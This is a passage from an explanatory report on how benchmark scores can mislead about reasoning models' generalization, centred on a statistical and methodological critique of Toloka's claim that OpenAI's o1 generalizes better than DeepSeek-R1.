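# Long-Tail and Novelty Benchmarks as Tests of Generalization and Robustness in Reasoning Models

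## Why a high score on a common test may not show generalization

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a grader marks the finished solution, and the training procedure makes the steps that led to a good mark more likely in later attempts.

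Developers and researchers use benchmarks to compare reasoning models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as a task plus a scoring rule that together stand for some ability of interest. In a driving test, for example, a short drive with an examiner stands for the ability to drive safely for years. GSM8K uses school word problems to test multi-step mathematical reasoning, and an answer counts only if it matches the key exactly. The usual score is accuracy, the share of problems that a model gets right. Whenever developers release a model, they quote a handful of standard benchmarks, including MATH-500 and AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

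A model's training distribution is the range of material it learned from and how often each kind occurs. For programming languages, public code gives a rough idea of the proportions. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) found 684,596 projects tagged "Python" on the code-hosting site GitHub, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, and 11 for Shakespeare, whose programs take the form of a play. These counts only approximate the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that most models have no public figures on how far their training data overlap with the tests, and that outsiders cannot measure this without access to the data. A claim that a problem is unfamiliar to a model is therefore usually an educated guess.

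Generalization means doing well on problems that differ from the ones in training. Robustness means giving equally good answers when a problem changes in ways that should not matter, such as renaming the people in it. People often take a high score on a standard benchmark as evidence of both.

### Three ways a high score can mislead

A model may score high on a common test because of contamination, the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in its training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer instead of working it out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents contamination in base models, the raw models that developers later train to follow instructions or to reason. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test problem, then let it keep generating text after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved a problem from HumanEval, a set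 of short Python tasks, then wrote out the next four problems of the test in order, with their reference solutions and a misspelling ("examble") from the original. Across the experiment, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval in this way, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked problem as wrong. ERNIE's average dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among four models, while the DeepSeek model's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked problems unaided, so 68.6 is a lower bound on its true score. Its original lead is still very weak evidence of better generalization. One defence against leaks is a private test set, which the makers withhold from the public so that nobody can train on it.

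A model's score can mislead even when no test questions have leaked into its training data, if the developer has trained it heavily on that kind of problem. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that such training distorts comparisons, though they do not regard it as malpractice. One model may beat another because it has had more practice. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect with school mathematics in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. A model that has seen three questions of one kind may have to reason through the fourth, whereas a model that has seen 10,000 can complete the next one by something like muscle memory.

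In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described the same effect by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that current models resemble the first. He suspected, based on his impression as an insider rather than on measurements, that developers who want good scores at release take ideas for training from the tests themselves.

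There is no sharp line between leaked test problems and heavy practice on similar ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish that data, for items that pose the same task as a test problem in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of contest problems from the site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these rewordings. A developer can therefore filter the training data in the usual way, report that it is clean, and still have trained the model on reworded test problems.

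Finally, a high score can mislead because the test covers too narrow a range of problems. A model may earn its score legitimately and still fail on problems just outside that range. Students take AIME without calculators, for example, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle. Bean and colleagues note that success on such problems would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. More than a quarter of the benchmarks in their review drew at least some of their problems from data that was conveniently available.

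Standard benchmarks also become saturated over time, meaning that leading models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Two models may tie at 96%, for example, only because the test has too few problems that are hard for them. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models. On 27 of them, at least one of the three companies' model families had reached 80%, and developers tended to report a benchmark less often once their scores on it were high.

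### Five kinds of unfamiliar problem

Researchers have responded with two kinds of unusual tests, on which practice should help less. A long-tail benchmark tests a subject, format or skill that is rare in training data and that developers seldom use to compare models. A novelty benchmark consists of tasks designed to be unlike anything the model has seen. A test can be unfamiliar to a model in at least five different ways.

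A model that scores well on a common subject may fail on a rare one. Sharma and Chopra took 80 short programming problems that the best models all solve in Python and set them in five obscure languages. No model solved more than 11.2% in any of these languages, although most prompts included documentation. Since the problems stayed the same, the change of language must explain the lower scores. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because the languages' inventors also made them awkward on purpose.

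A test may also require a rare skill in a common subject. For example, a model that has solved thousands of calculus problems may have had little practice marking another solver's work.

A third possibility is new problems of a known kind, such as next year's exam. DeepSWE, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI tracks, has 113 programming tasks written from scratch for 91 open-source projects. New problems protect a test against leaks, at least at first, but a model may still have trained on thousands of similar tasks.

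Some tests change a detail of an existing problem, such as its wording or numbers, and leave the rest in place. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two agents on 89 DeepSWE tasks with modified requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the changed requirements made tasks harder. Changes that don't affect difficulty are a cleaner test of robustness. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* applies natural variations to simple problems and reports marked failures in most leading models of its time.

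Lastly, the rules themselves may be new, as in ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games in which the model must work out unstated rules. Such tests come closest to measuring generalization in the strict sense, as long as developers do not train on similar puzzles.

### The argument from unusual tests

Comparisons of reasoning models on unusual tests tend to rest on the same argument. If two models tie on standard benchmarks but one falls well behind on unusual tests, that model must generalize less well, because practice can produce a tie on familiar problems but helps less on unfamiliar ones. Toloka, a data company, made this argument directly in *R1 is not on par with o1*, published in early 2025. The two models had scored about equally on common tests, but R1 had trailed on unusual ones, and Toloka concluded that "o1 has greater generalization and reliability than R1".

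Suppose model A solves 95% of familiar problems and 70% of unfamiliar ones, while model B solves 96% of familiar problems and 40% of unfamiliar ones. Each model's score on a mixed test is the average of its two rates, weighted by the share of each kind of problem in the test.

| Familiar share of the test (invented figures) | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 | 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 40 = 90.4 | 2.1 |
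| 20% | 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75.0 | 0.2 × 96 + 0.8 × 40 = 51.2 | 23.8 |

Both models stay the same from row to row. Their scores look about equal when 90% of the problems are familiar, and B scores higher when that share rises above about 97%. A real weakness can therefore barely show in a standard score.

Anyone who knows the four rates can calculate the score on any mixture, but a reader who sees only the scores 75.0 and 51.2 cannot tell why B did badly. B may generalize poorly, or it may lack something else that the unusual test happened to require.

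### Six rival explanations

A lower score on an unusual test can come from weaker generalization, but also from missing knowledge, the answer format, reasoning effort, the harness, the choice of test, or chance. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) provide a case for testing these explanations in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave six coding agents (models that can edit files and run programs) the 80 problems in four of the obscure languages. Two of the agents showed the familiar pattern.

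| Test (% solved) | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real Python projects) | 76.8 | 78.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 83.9 | 84.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | 50.8 | 75.1 |
| Four obscure languages, average | 11.3 | 99.7 |

The most obvious alternative explanation for a low score is missing knowledge. A quick-witted person who has never watched cricket will still miss a joke about it. Bean and colleagues advise researchers to test the necessary knowledge separately and adjust the score for it. In the language experiment, some weaker agents lacked know-how. When Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a small library of helper code with no solutions in it, the number of Brainfuck problems it solved rose from 12 to 64. Written advice on the same strategy left the number at 12. The library barely helped Claude Haiku 4.5, which went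 from 4 to 7, so some gaps remain after this kind of help. The researchers did not try the library on Kimi.

The answer format matters because grading is usually automated. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues require structured output, which can itself be hard to produce. In the original EsoLang-Bench, a program's output had to match the expected output byte for byte on all six test cases, so a stray space could lose the model all credit for the problem.

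Reasoning effort is the setting or limit that controls how long a model may reason before it answers, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A model that hits the limit halfway through a sound calculation gets no credit for it. In the experiment, GPT-5.4 ran at "xhigh" effort and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini at medium, so the 67-point gap between them cannot be attributed to the model alone. A larger token allowance helped the stronger agents but hardly changed the weaker ones' scores.

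The harness is the software around a model during a test, and it controls what the model sees, remembers and is allowed to do. Changing the harness raised GPT-5.4 xhigh's score from 11.2% to 100% on problems in Befunge-98, a language whose programs run across a two-dimensional grid. In the original benchmark, the model could revise a program up to five times after seeing its errors. In the later experiment, it had files, a persistent workspace and unlimited trial runs.

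Much of the agent's success in the hardest languages came from writing Python programs that generated the obscure code. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, its Brainfuck total fell from 79 to 29. The agent had turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, which is an impressive way to adapt but a different skill from writing Brainfuck.

The difference in harness probably does not explain Kimi's lower scores. Kimi ran in the OpenCode harness and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, but GPT-5.4 did about as well when the researchers ran it in OpenCode for two of the languages. Few comparisons include such a check. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that make programs run faster, reports scores for pairs of model and harness.

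Whether two models appear tied or far apart can depend on which tests are chosen. Kimi and GPT-5.4 match on SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench but are 24 points apart on Terminal-Bench, which is also a mainstream benchmark, so they appear equal only if Terminal-Bench is left out. The choice matters among unusual tests too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ties with GPT-5.4 in Whitespace, a language of spaces, tabs and line breaks, where it solved every problem. In Brainfuck it solved only 15% and trails GPT-5.4 by 84 points. Nwadike and colleagues note that this dependence on the choice of test already has a name, the "Benchmark Lottery".

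### Chance and the standard error

Any benchmark holds only a sample of the problems that its makers could have set, and a model may be lucky or unlucky in the draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urges researchers to treat a score as an estimate and to state its precision. For a model that solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of the score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

Testing a model on many equal-sized sets of problems drawn from the same large pool would give scores that scatter around the model's true rate. The standard error is the typical size of that scatter. About two scores in three fall within one standard error of the true rate, and about 19 in 20 fall within two. Halving the standard error takes four times as many problems. A score of 80% has a standard error of 7.3 points on 30 problems and 1.8 points on 500.

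Suppose each test in the invented example has 100 problems. On the mostly familiar test, the standard errors are 2.6 points for A and 2.9 for B. If the two errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of 4.0 points (the square root of the sum of the squares), so a gap of 2.1 points could easily be luck. The test would need about 1,400 problems for that gap to reach two standard errors. On the mostly unfamiliar test, the gap of 23.8 points has a standard error of 6.6, so luck is a poor explanation. Luck is also a poor explanation for Kimi's 11.3%, since Sharma and colleagues give a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.9 points.

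In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on 2,000 closely similar mathematics problems, then tested it on five sets of 80 problems, each less like the training set than the one before. After training, the model scored 17.5 percentage points higher on the most similar set and 2.5 points lower on the least similar. The researchers infer that narrow training can do harm. The gain is a little over twice its standard error, but the loss amounts to two problems out of 80, far too few to show harm.

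The simple formula for standard error can make a test score look more precise than it is, because researchers often ask a model the same question several times and the repeated answers are not independent evidence. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, cites Miller for the point that the correct standard error can be more than three times the naive one. The same paper reanalyses a public ranking of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

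## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on common and unusual tests

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. DeepSeek (2025) opened its announcement with "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1". This made news because of R1's price. According to VentureBeat, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Within weeks, DeepSeek's app had replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had dropped 17%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reserved judgment until people had tried R1 in practice.

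### DeepSeek's evidence for parity

*DeepSeek-R1*, a technical paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), reports the figures behind the announcement. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500 to o1's 96.4%, and 79.8% on AIME 2024 to o1's 79.2%. In programming, R1 scored slightly higher than o1 on LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified and slightly lower on contest problems from Codeforces. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, a news report of the time, says R1 beat o1 on five of 11 benchmarks.

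This is weaker evidence of equality than it looks. DeepSeek tested only R1 and copied o1's scores from official reports, because its researchers had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China. MATH-500 was close to saturated for both models. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and the gap between two models that score about 80% on it has a standard error of about 10 points (probably less when both take the same exam), so they could easily have tied even if one was several points better.

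Contamination is also possible. DeepSeek removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or its solution, including about six million texts in mathematics. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this filter misses paraphrases and that benchmarks released before 2024 may have leaked into the training data.

The paper also reports large leads for o1 of 17 points on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, and 8 points on Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing.

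### Toloka's reply

Toloka's research team replied a few weeks after the release with tests on niche parts of mathematics and programming, rarely tested subjects and skills, and competition problems published after both models came out. The table gives its scores in percent. Toloka included o1-mini, a smaller, cheaper reasoning model from OpenAI, only for the unusual domains.

| Kind of test | Test | o1 | R1 | o1-mini | o1's lead |
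|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | MATH-500 | 96.4 | 97.3 | | −0.9 |
| | AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 79.8 | | −0.6 |
| | Codeforces (percentile among human contestants) | 96.6 | 96.3 | | 0.3 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 63.4 | 65.9 | | −2.5 |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 48.9 | 49.2 | | −0.3 |
| | DROP (reading comprehension) | 90.2 | 92.2 | | −2.0 |
| | MMLU (general knowledge) | 91.8 | 90.8 | | 1.0 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 75.7 | 71.5 | | 4.2 |
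| | SimpleQA | 47.0 | 30.1 | | 16.9 |
| | LiveBench, data science | 65.5 | 69.8 | | −4.3 |
| | LiveBench, instruction following | 81.6 | 80.5 | | 1.1 |
| | LiveBench, reasoning | 91.6 | 83.2 | | 8.4 |
| | LiveBench, language | 65.4 | 48.5 | | 16.9 |
| Niche part of a familiar subject | U-MATH (harder text problems) | 90.5 | 88.2 | | 2.3 |
| | Aider Polyglot | 61.7 | 56.9 | | 4.8 |
| Unusual domain | μ-MATH (F1) | 90.1 | 84.3 | 83.4 | 5.8 |
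| | ARC-AGI-1 | 32.0 | 15.8 | 7.8 | 16.2 |
| | LLM Chess (games won against a random opponent) | 57.4 | 22.6 | 30.0 | 34.8 |
| | NPR Sunday Puzzle (radio word puzzles) | 59.0 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 24.0 |
| | NYT Connections (newspaper word puzzles) | 70.8 | 38.6 | 27.0 | 32.2 |
| Newly published | AIME 2025 | 79.2 | 70.0 | | 9.2 |

To show that R1 is also less reliable, Toloka cited hallucination rates of 14.3% for R1 and 2.4% for o1. It also cited jailbreak success rates of 100% for R1 and 26% for the earlier o1-preview. These figures concern factual accuracy and safety rather than generalization.

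o1 leads on all eight tests outside the common group, as Toloka's argument predicts. The common group is less even than the argument needs, however. o1 leads by 16.9 points on SimpleQA and by the same margin on LiveBench's language questions, which is more than its lead on U-MATH, Aider Polyglot or μ-MATH. Toloka mentions that people put such differences down to a difference of focus in training, with R1 concentrating on mathematics and code. If focus can explain a gap of 17 points in grammar and comprehension, it can also explain a gap of 5 points in code editing. It is also unclear which group SimpleQA belongs to. Developers quote it often, yet Guo and colleagues describe it as a test of long-tail knowledge.

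### U-MATH: university mathematics

Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues (2024) built U-MATH from 1,100 problems in university teaching materials. The problems cover six subjects, and about a fifth include an image. They had not been published before, so they are unlikely to be in the web data used to train models before the release. Answers are free-form, and a language model marks each one against a reference answer.

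Toloka's scores of 90.5 and 88.2 exclude problems with images and the two easier subjects, algebra and precalculus, which leaves about 600 problems. With that many problems, the standard error of the gap is about 1.8 points, so a 2.3-point lead could easily be luck. On all the text problems, o1 scored 93.1% and R1 91.3%. Toloka says in a footnote that the margins on MATH-500, AIME and U-MATH are small and that it is reporting "impressions rather than reliably identifiable score gaps".

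If anything, the result reflects well on R1, which came within about two points of o1 on unpublished coursework after training on competition problems. Guo and colleagues took the mathematics problems for R1's reinforcement learning only from competitions held before 2023, and the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, before U-MATH came out. The base model's training data certainly included plenty of calculus, though, so the subject was not new to it.

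The text problems were also becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models. On Toloka's *U-MATH / μ-MATH leaderboard*, OpenAI's small o3-mini scores 89.5% on the harder set, between R1's and o1's scores.

### Aider Polyglot: code editing in six languages

Aider is a programming tool that lets a language model edit the files in a project. Its developers replaced their old benchmark in December 2024, when the best models were solving more than 80% of it. To make the new one, they gave seven models all 697 exercises that the teaching site Exercism offers in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, then kept the 225 that three or fewer models solved (Aider, 2024). A model has to write its changes in a set format and gets two attempts at each exercise. If the first attempt fails, the model sees the results of the unit tests, small automatic checks of the code, before it tries again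 (Epoch AI, *Aider Polyglot*).

Toloka considers this a niche test because most coding benchmarks ask for new programs in Python. But all six languages are among the most popular in the world, and the exercises are public. Aider's developers selected the exercises for difficulty rather than rarity.

In Aider's published runs, o1 solved 139 of the 225 exercises and R1 solved 128. The gap of 4.9 percentage points has a standard error of about 4.6, so it could be due to chance. Scores also vary between repeated runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored 45.3% in December 2024 and 51.6% in January 2025 with the same edit format, a larger difference than the one between o1 and R1. R1 scored 53.3% in DeepSeek's own run and 56.9% in Aider's.

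Reasoning effort may have mattered too. Aider ran o1 at high effort, and o3-mini's score rose from 53.8% at medium effort to 60.4% at high. The answer format did not hold R1 back, since R1 produced well-formed edits slightly more often than o1.

R1 solved more exercises at the first attempt, 60 to o1's 53. o1 took the lead after the models saw the test results, repairing 86 of its 172 failures while R1 repaired 68 of its 165. o1 was therefore better at using feedback in this run, though that difference is also less than two standard errors.

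In another experiment, Aider (2025) had R1 plan each solution and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the edits. The pair scored 64.0%, higher than o1 alone, at about a fourteenth of the cost. The same arrangement did not improve o1's score. R1's plans were evidently good enough for a score at o1's level, and R1 may have lost points when it wrote the edits itself.

DeepSeek had a simpler explanation for R1's lower score. Guo and colleagues had used few software engineering tasks in reinforcement learning because these tasks take a long time to grade, which slows training. They expected the next version to do better. Their scores for earlier versions of R1 support this explanation.

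| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Instruction following (IFEval) | Aider Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 95.9 | 77.9 | 46.6 | 12.2 |
| R1 Dev1 (a few thousand worked examples) | 94.2 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 6.7 |
| R1 Dev2 (plus reinforcement learning on reasoning) | 95.9 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 25.6 |
| R1 Dev3 (plus examples of general writing and code engineering) | 95.4 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 44.8 |
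| R1 (plus reinforcement learning on mixed tasks) | 97.3 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 53.3 |

R1-Zero and R1 share a base model and score within two points of each other on both mathematics tests, but R1-Zero scores 41 points lower on Aider Polyglot. The training history suggests that R1-Zero trails because it had not been trained for code editing, rather than because it generalizes far worse. The Aider score rose from 25.6 to 44.8, one of its largest jumps, when DeepSeek added general text and code engineering to the training examples, and Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement to that material. R1-Zero was also poor at following instructions, which probably lowered its score on a test that requires edits in an exact format.

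### μ-MATH: judging solutions instead of writing them

μ-MATH contains 1,084 solutions that language models wrote to U-MATH problems. The model under test receives the reference answer and has to decide whether the solution is correct. This can be harder than it sounds, because two correct answers may look quite different. One solution may end in x² + x, for example, where the reference answer has x(x + 1).

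Suppose a model judges 100 solutions, of which 50 are correct and 50 are incorrect. It accepts 38 of the correct ones and 4 of the incorrect ones. Its true positive rate is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, 38 out of 50, or 76%. Its true negative rate is the share of incorrect solutions that it rejects, 46 out of 50, or 92%. Its precision is the share of accepted solutions that really are correct, 38 out of 42, or 90.5%. F1 combines precision with the true positive rate in a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

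F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate) = 2 × 0.905 × 0.76 / (0.905 + 0.76) = 0.826

The same calculation for incorrect solutions, counting rejections instead of acceptances, gives 0.852. μ-MATH reports the mean of the two values, here 83.9%.

Toloka would call this judge conservative. Conservative judges tend to reject correct solutions whose form differs from the reference answer. Lenient judges write long derivations and are better at comparing complicated expressions, but they more easily lose track of the derivation and accept incorrect solutions. A lenient judge that accepted 46 of the correct solutions and 12 of the incorrect ones would have a true positive rate of 92% and a true negative rate of 76%. Its μ-MATH score would again be 83.9%, so the score alone cannot show which kind of mistake a judge tends to make.

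The separate rates show it. Chernyshev and colleagues report one set of results, which Toloka used in its reply, and the leaderboard lists another.

| | o1 | R1 | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper: F1 | 90.1 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Paper: true positive rate | 91.4 | 77.3 | 78.5 |
| Paper: true negative rate | 88.6 | 92.2 | 88.8 |
| Leaderboard: F1 | 89.5 | 82.2 | 84.8 |
| Leaderboard: true positive rate | 90.6 | 76.8 | 83.3 |
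| Leaderboard: true negative rate | 88.4 | 87.7 | 86.2 |

R1 is a conservative judge. In the paper's results it caught more of the incorrect solutions than o1 did, but it also rejected nearly a quarter of the correct ones. Toloka's team read R1's reasoning and found that it often fixated on small details of the reference answer. (R1 was also one of the three models that graded the U-MATH answers for Toloka's reply.)

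o1's lead on μ-MATH is unlikely to be due to chance. It is 5.8 points in one set of results and 7.3 in the other, roughly four or five standard errors for a test of this size. It is less clear whether R1 beats o1-mini, since R1 is slightly ahead in the paper and slightly behind on the leaderboard.

The lead is harder to interpret. R1 solves more than 90% of U-MATH's text problems, so it can do the mathematics, but it has trouble deciding how strictly to compare two answers. Guo and colleagues warn that R1 is sensitive to the wording of prompts, and a clearer instruction about equivalent answers might have helped. Toloka regards judging as a separate skill, and found that among models without reasoning training, the best problem solvers tended to be worse judges. If judging is a separate skill, a low μ-MATH score may reflect a lack of that skill, and is weak evidence of how a model would handle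 unfamiliar problems in general.

### Whether the difference is qualitative

In the full title of its article, Toloka says that the difference between the models "is qualitative, not quantitative". Comparing them with o1-mini offers some support for this. R1's score is closer to o1-mini's than to o1's on all five tests in the unusual domains, but closer to o1's in mathematics and coding. o1-mini scores 75.8% on the harder U-MATH problems and 32.9% on Aider Polyglot, far below both R1 and o1. R1 keeps up with o1 in the subjects where DeepSeek concentrated its training and falls behind elsewhere, whereas a slightly weaker version of o1 should trail by a similar amount everywhere.

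That pattern is real, but one would expect it from two companies that trained their models on different things. The scores on the three tests examined here do not support Toloka's stronger claim that o1 is "in a league of its own" and that its contrast with R1 goes well beyond a difference of emphasis. The gaps on U-MATH and Aider Polyglot could be due to chance, and on μ-MATH both models make both kinds of mistake in different proportions. Toloka's case for a difference in kind therefore rests mostly on the puzzles and the chess games, where R1 sometimes failed in ways that o1 did not, such as writing that it was giving up.

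Toloka's article recommends training on a wider range of subjects and on better examples of reasoning, but this recommendation also fits poorly with the article's title. If more varied data can close the gap, the gap is quantitative, because it depends on how much relevant training a model has had.

Toloka sells the kind of data it recommends. The article calls expert data from many fields "Toloka's specialty" and notes that U-MATH comes from a larger dataset that the company built for training. Toloka therefore has a reason to favour an explanation based on a lack of varied data, though this does not make the scores wrong, and outside groups produced most of them. DeepSeek had an equally clear interest in announcing that R1 matched o1.

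### Choosing the tests after the release

Toloka chose its tests when R1 was already public and results for both models were available, so the selection could have favored one model. If 30 unusual tests had existed at the time, two equally good models would each have led on about 15 of them, and an author could have filled a table with eight wins for either one. If someone had picked eight tests blindly, the chance that a named one of two such models would lead on all eight would be 1 in 256.

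An author can favor results that fit the argument without acting in bad faith, because those results look more relevant. Toloka mentions, for example, that many people found R1's writing more creative than o1's and that some independent evaluations agreed. Creative writing is also outside R1's focus on mathematics and code, but the article treats it as a matter of style and leaves it out of the comparison of generalization.

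Selective choice of tests could easily produce a lead of 2 or 5 points between equally capable models, but it is unlikely to produce a lead of 30 points on a test of reasonable size. U-MATH and Aider Polyglot also appeared before R1, so nobody designed them to expose R1's weaknesses. A fairer comparison would choose the tests in advance and then run both models on all of them under the same conditions.

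### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek released an updated model, R1-0528, on 28 May 2025. DeepSeek reported that it scored 71.6% on Aider Polyglot, up from 53.3% for the original January model. Epoch AI lists the two scores as 71% and 57%. Both sources put R1-0528 above o1, which scored 61.7%. DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, reached 74.5% according to AI Stats' *Aider Polyglot*, a page that collects published scores.

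OpenAI also had a newer model, o3, which had scored 79.6% in April 2025. The best score that Epoch AI lists for any model is 88%, which leaves little room to distinguish the top models.

No such follow-up is possible for U-MATH because Toloka's leaderboard has no DeepSeek reasoning model later than the original R1. OpenAI's o1 still leads that leaderboard.

DeepSeek had blamed R1's low score on Aider Polyglot on a shortage of software engineering tasks in training, and the rise matches its prediction. The rise counts against the idea that the low score reflected a lasting difference in kind. It does not show that the new model generalizes better, because DeepSeek may have closed the gap by training on similar tasks, and the exercises were already public. R1-0528 also reasoned at greater length, using nearly twice as many tokens on AIME 2025 as R1 had. Results from a model released in May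 also cannot settle whether o1 generalized better than the January version of R1.

Progress was slower on at least one test further from DeepSeek's usual training. Epoch AI reports that R1-0528 scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1, up from 16% for the January model but well below the 32% that Toloka reported for o1.

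## Radio and newspaper word puzzles

Two of the unusual tests that support Toloka's argument use word puzzles that many Americans solve for fun. The public radio network NPR broadcasts one kind every Sunday, and the *New York Times* publishes the other every day.

### Turning a radio programme into a benchmark

The Sunday Puzzle has run on NPR since 1987. Each week its host, Will Shortz, gives listeners a short challenge, usually some form of wordplay. In *PhD Knowledge Not Required*, Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from these challenges. Many recent tests are so specialized that only experts can tell whether an answer is right. The researchers wanted problems that are hard to solve but that most people can check.

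The researchers scraped thirteen years of transcripts from the web and edited the challenges by hand, adding context that listeners had at the time. One challenge asked for a prominent film "of last year" with two W's as its initials, so they specified 2013 (the answer is *The Wolf of Wall Street*). Another asked for a greeting from "another country", which they changed to a country that is not the United States (the answer, "ni hao", is an anagram of Hanoi). Where an official answer included an explanation, they kept only the answer. They removed challenges with many valid solutions, such as one that asked for four rhyming four-letter words with four different vowels and drew 1,500 correct entries. This left 594 problems. The version printed in December 2025, under the title *ReasoningWeekly*, has 613.

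Each model received only the text of the challenge. A program marked a response correct if it contained every phrase of the official answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, so the answer format is unlikely to have lowered any model's score by much.

The rule can also mark a wrong response correct, because a response that mentions many candidates may include the right one by accident. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, warns of such false positives on this type of puzzle. These false positives probably did not create o1's lead over R1. Wu and colleagues found 29 responses in which R1 proposed an answer, withdrew it and tried another, in one case 58 times, so a lenient rule would if anything have helped R1.

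### Why the puzzles are hard to solve and easy to check

One challenge asks for a seven-letter food that becomes two synonyms when its first letter moves to the fifth position. A solver might try "pancake", which becomes ANCAPKE, or "lettuce", which becomes ETTULCE, but neither splits into two words. The answer is "brisket", which becomes RISKBET, or "risk" and "bet".

Each check takes a few seconds and requires only spelling and an ordinary vocabulary. Thinking of brisket is the hard part, because many foods could be the answer until the solver checks them.

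The researchers tested how well R1 could recognize correct answers, as distinct from finding them. For 242 challenges, they showed R1 one correct and one incorrect response of its own and asked it to choose the correct one. It did so 90% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They repeated the test on 69 challenges that o1 had solved and R1 never had, using o1's correct responses, and R1 chose correctly in 96% of them. R1 may have picked some of the o1 responses because they were better written, but it could evidently recognize many answers that it had failed to find.

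Nobody knows how many listeners try a given puzzle and fail, so there is no human success rate to compare with the models' scores. The programme reaches about three million listeners a week, and 1,500 correct entries counts as a notably high number. People also have several days to answer, and some challenges include instructions to use a dictionary or an atlas.

### The size of o1's lead

| Model | Problems solved (%) |
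|---|---|
| o1 | 61 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 45 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 37 |
| R1 | 36 |
| GPT-4.5 (not a reasoning model) | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 11 |

These scores come from the latest full version of the paper. Toloka's table lists 59% for o1 and 35% for R1, the same figures news reports gave in February 2025.

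The 25-point gap between o1 and R1 on 594 problems is about nine times its standard error of 2.8 points, so chance cannot explain it. The two models were only about four points apart on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from medium to high increased its score on this benchmark by 11 points, almost half the gap between R1 and o1. R1 has no effort setting, but it could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. Its accuracy stopped improving well before 20,000 tokens, so a higher limit would probably not have brought it near o1.

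The size of the gap between models also depends on which of the programme's puzzles a benchmark uses. An earlier benchmark used the quicker puzzles that Shortz gives a contestant live on air. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 65.6% on them and o3-mini scored 77.7%, a gap of 12 points. The gap between the two models was 31 points on the weekly challenges.

### Giving up and failing to stop

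DeepSeek lets users read R1's reasoning, so Wu and colleagues could look for where it went wrong. R1 wrote "I give up" on 142 of the 594 challenges (24%), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 18.

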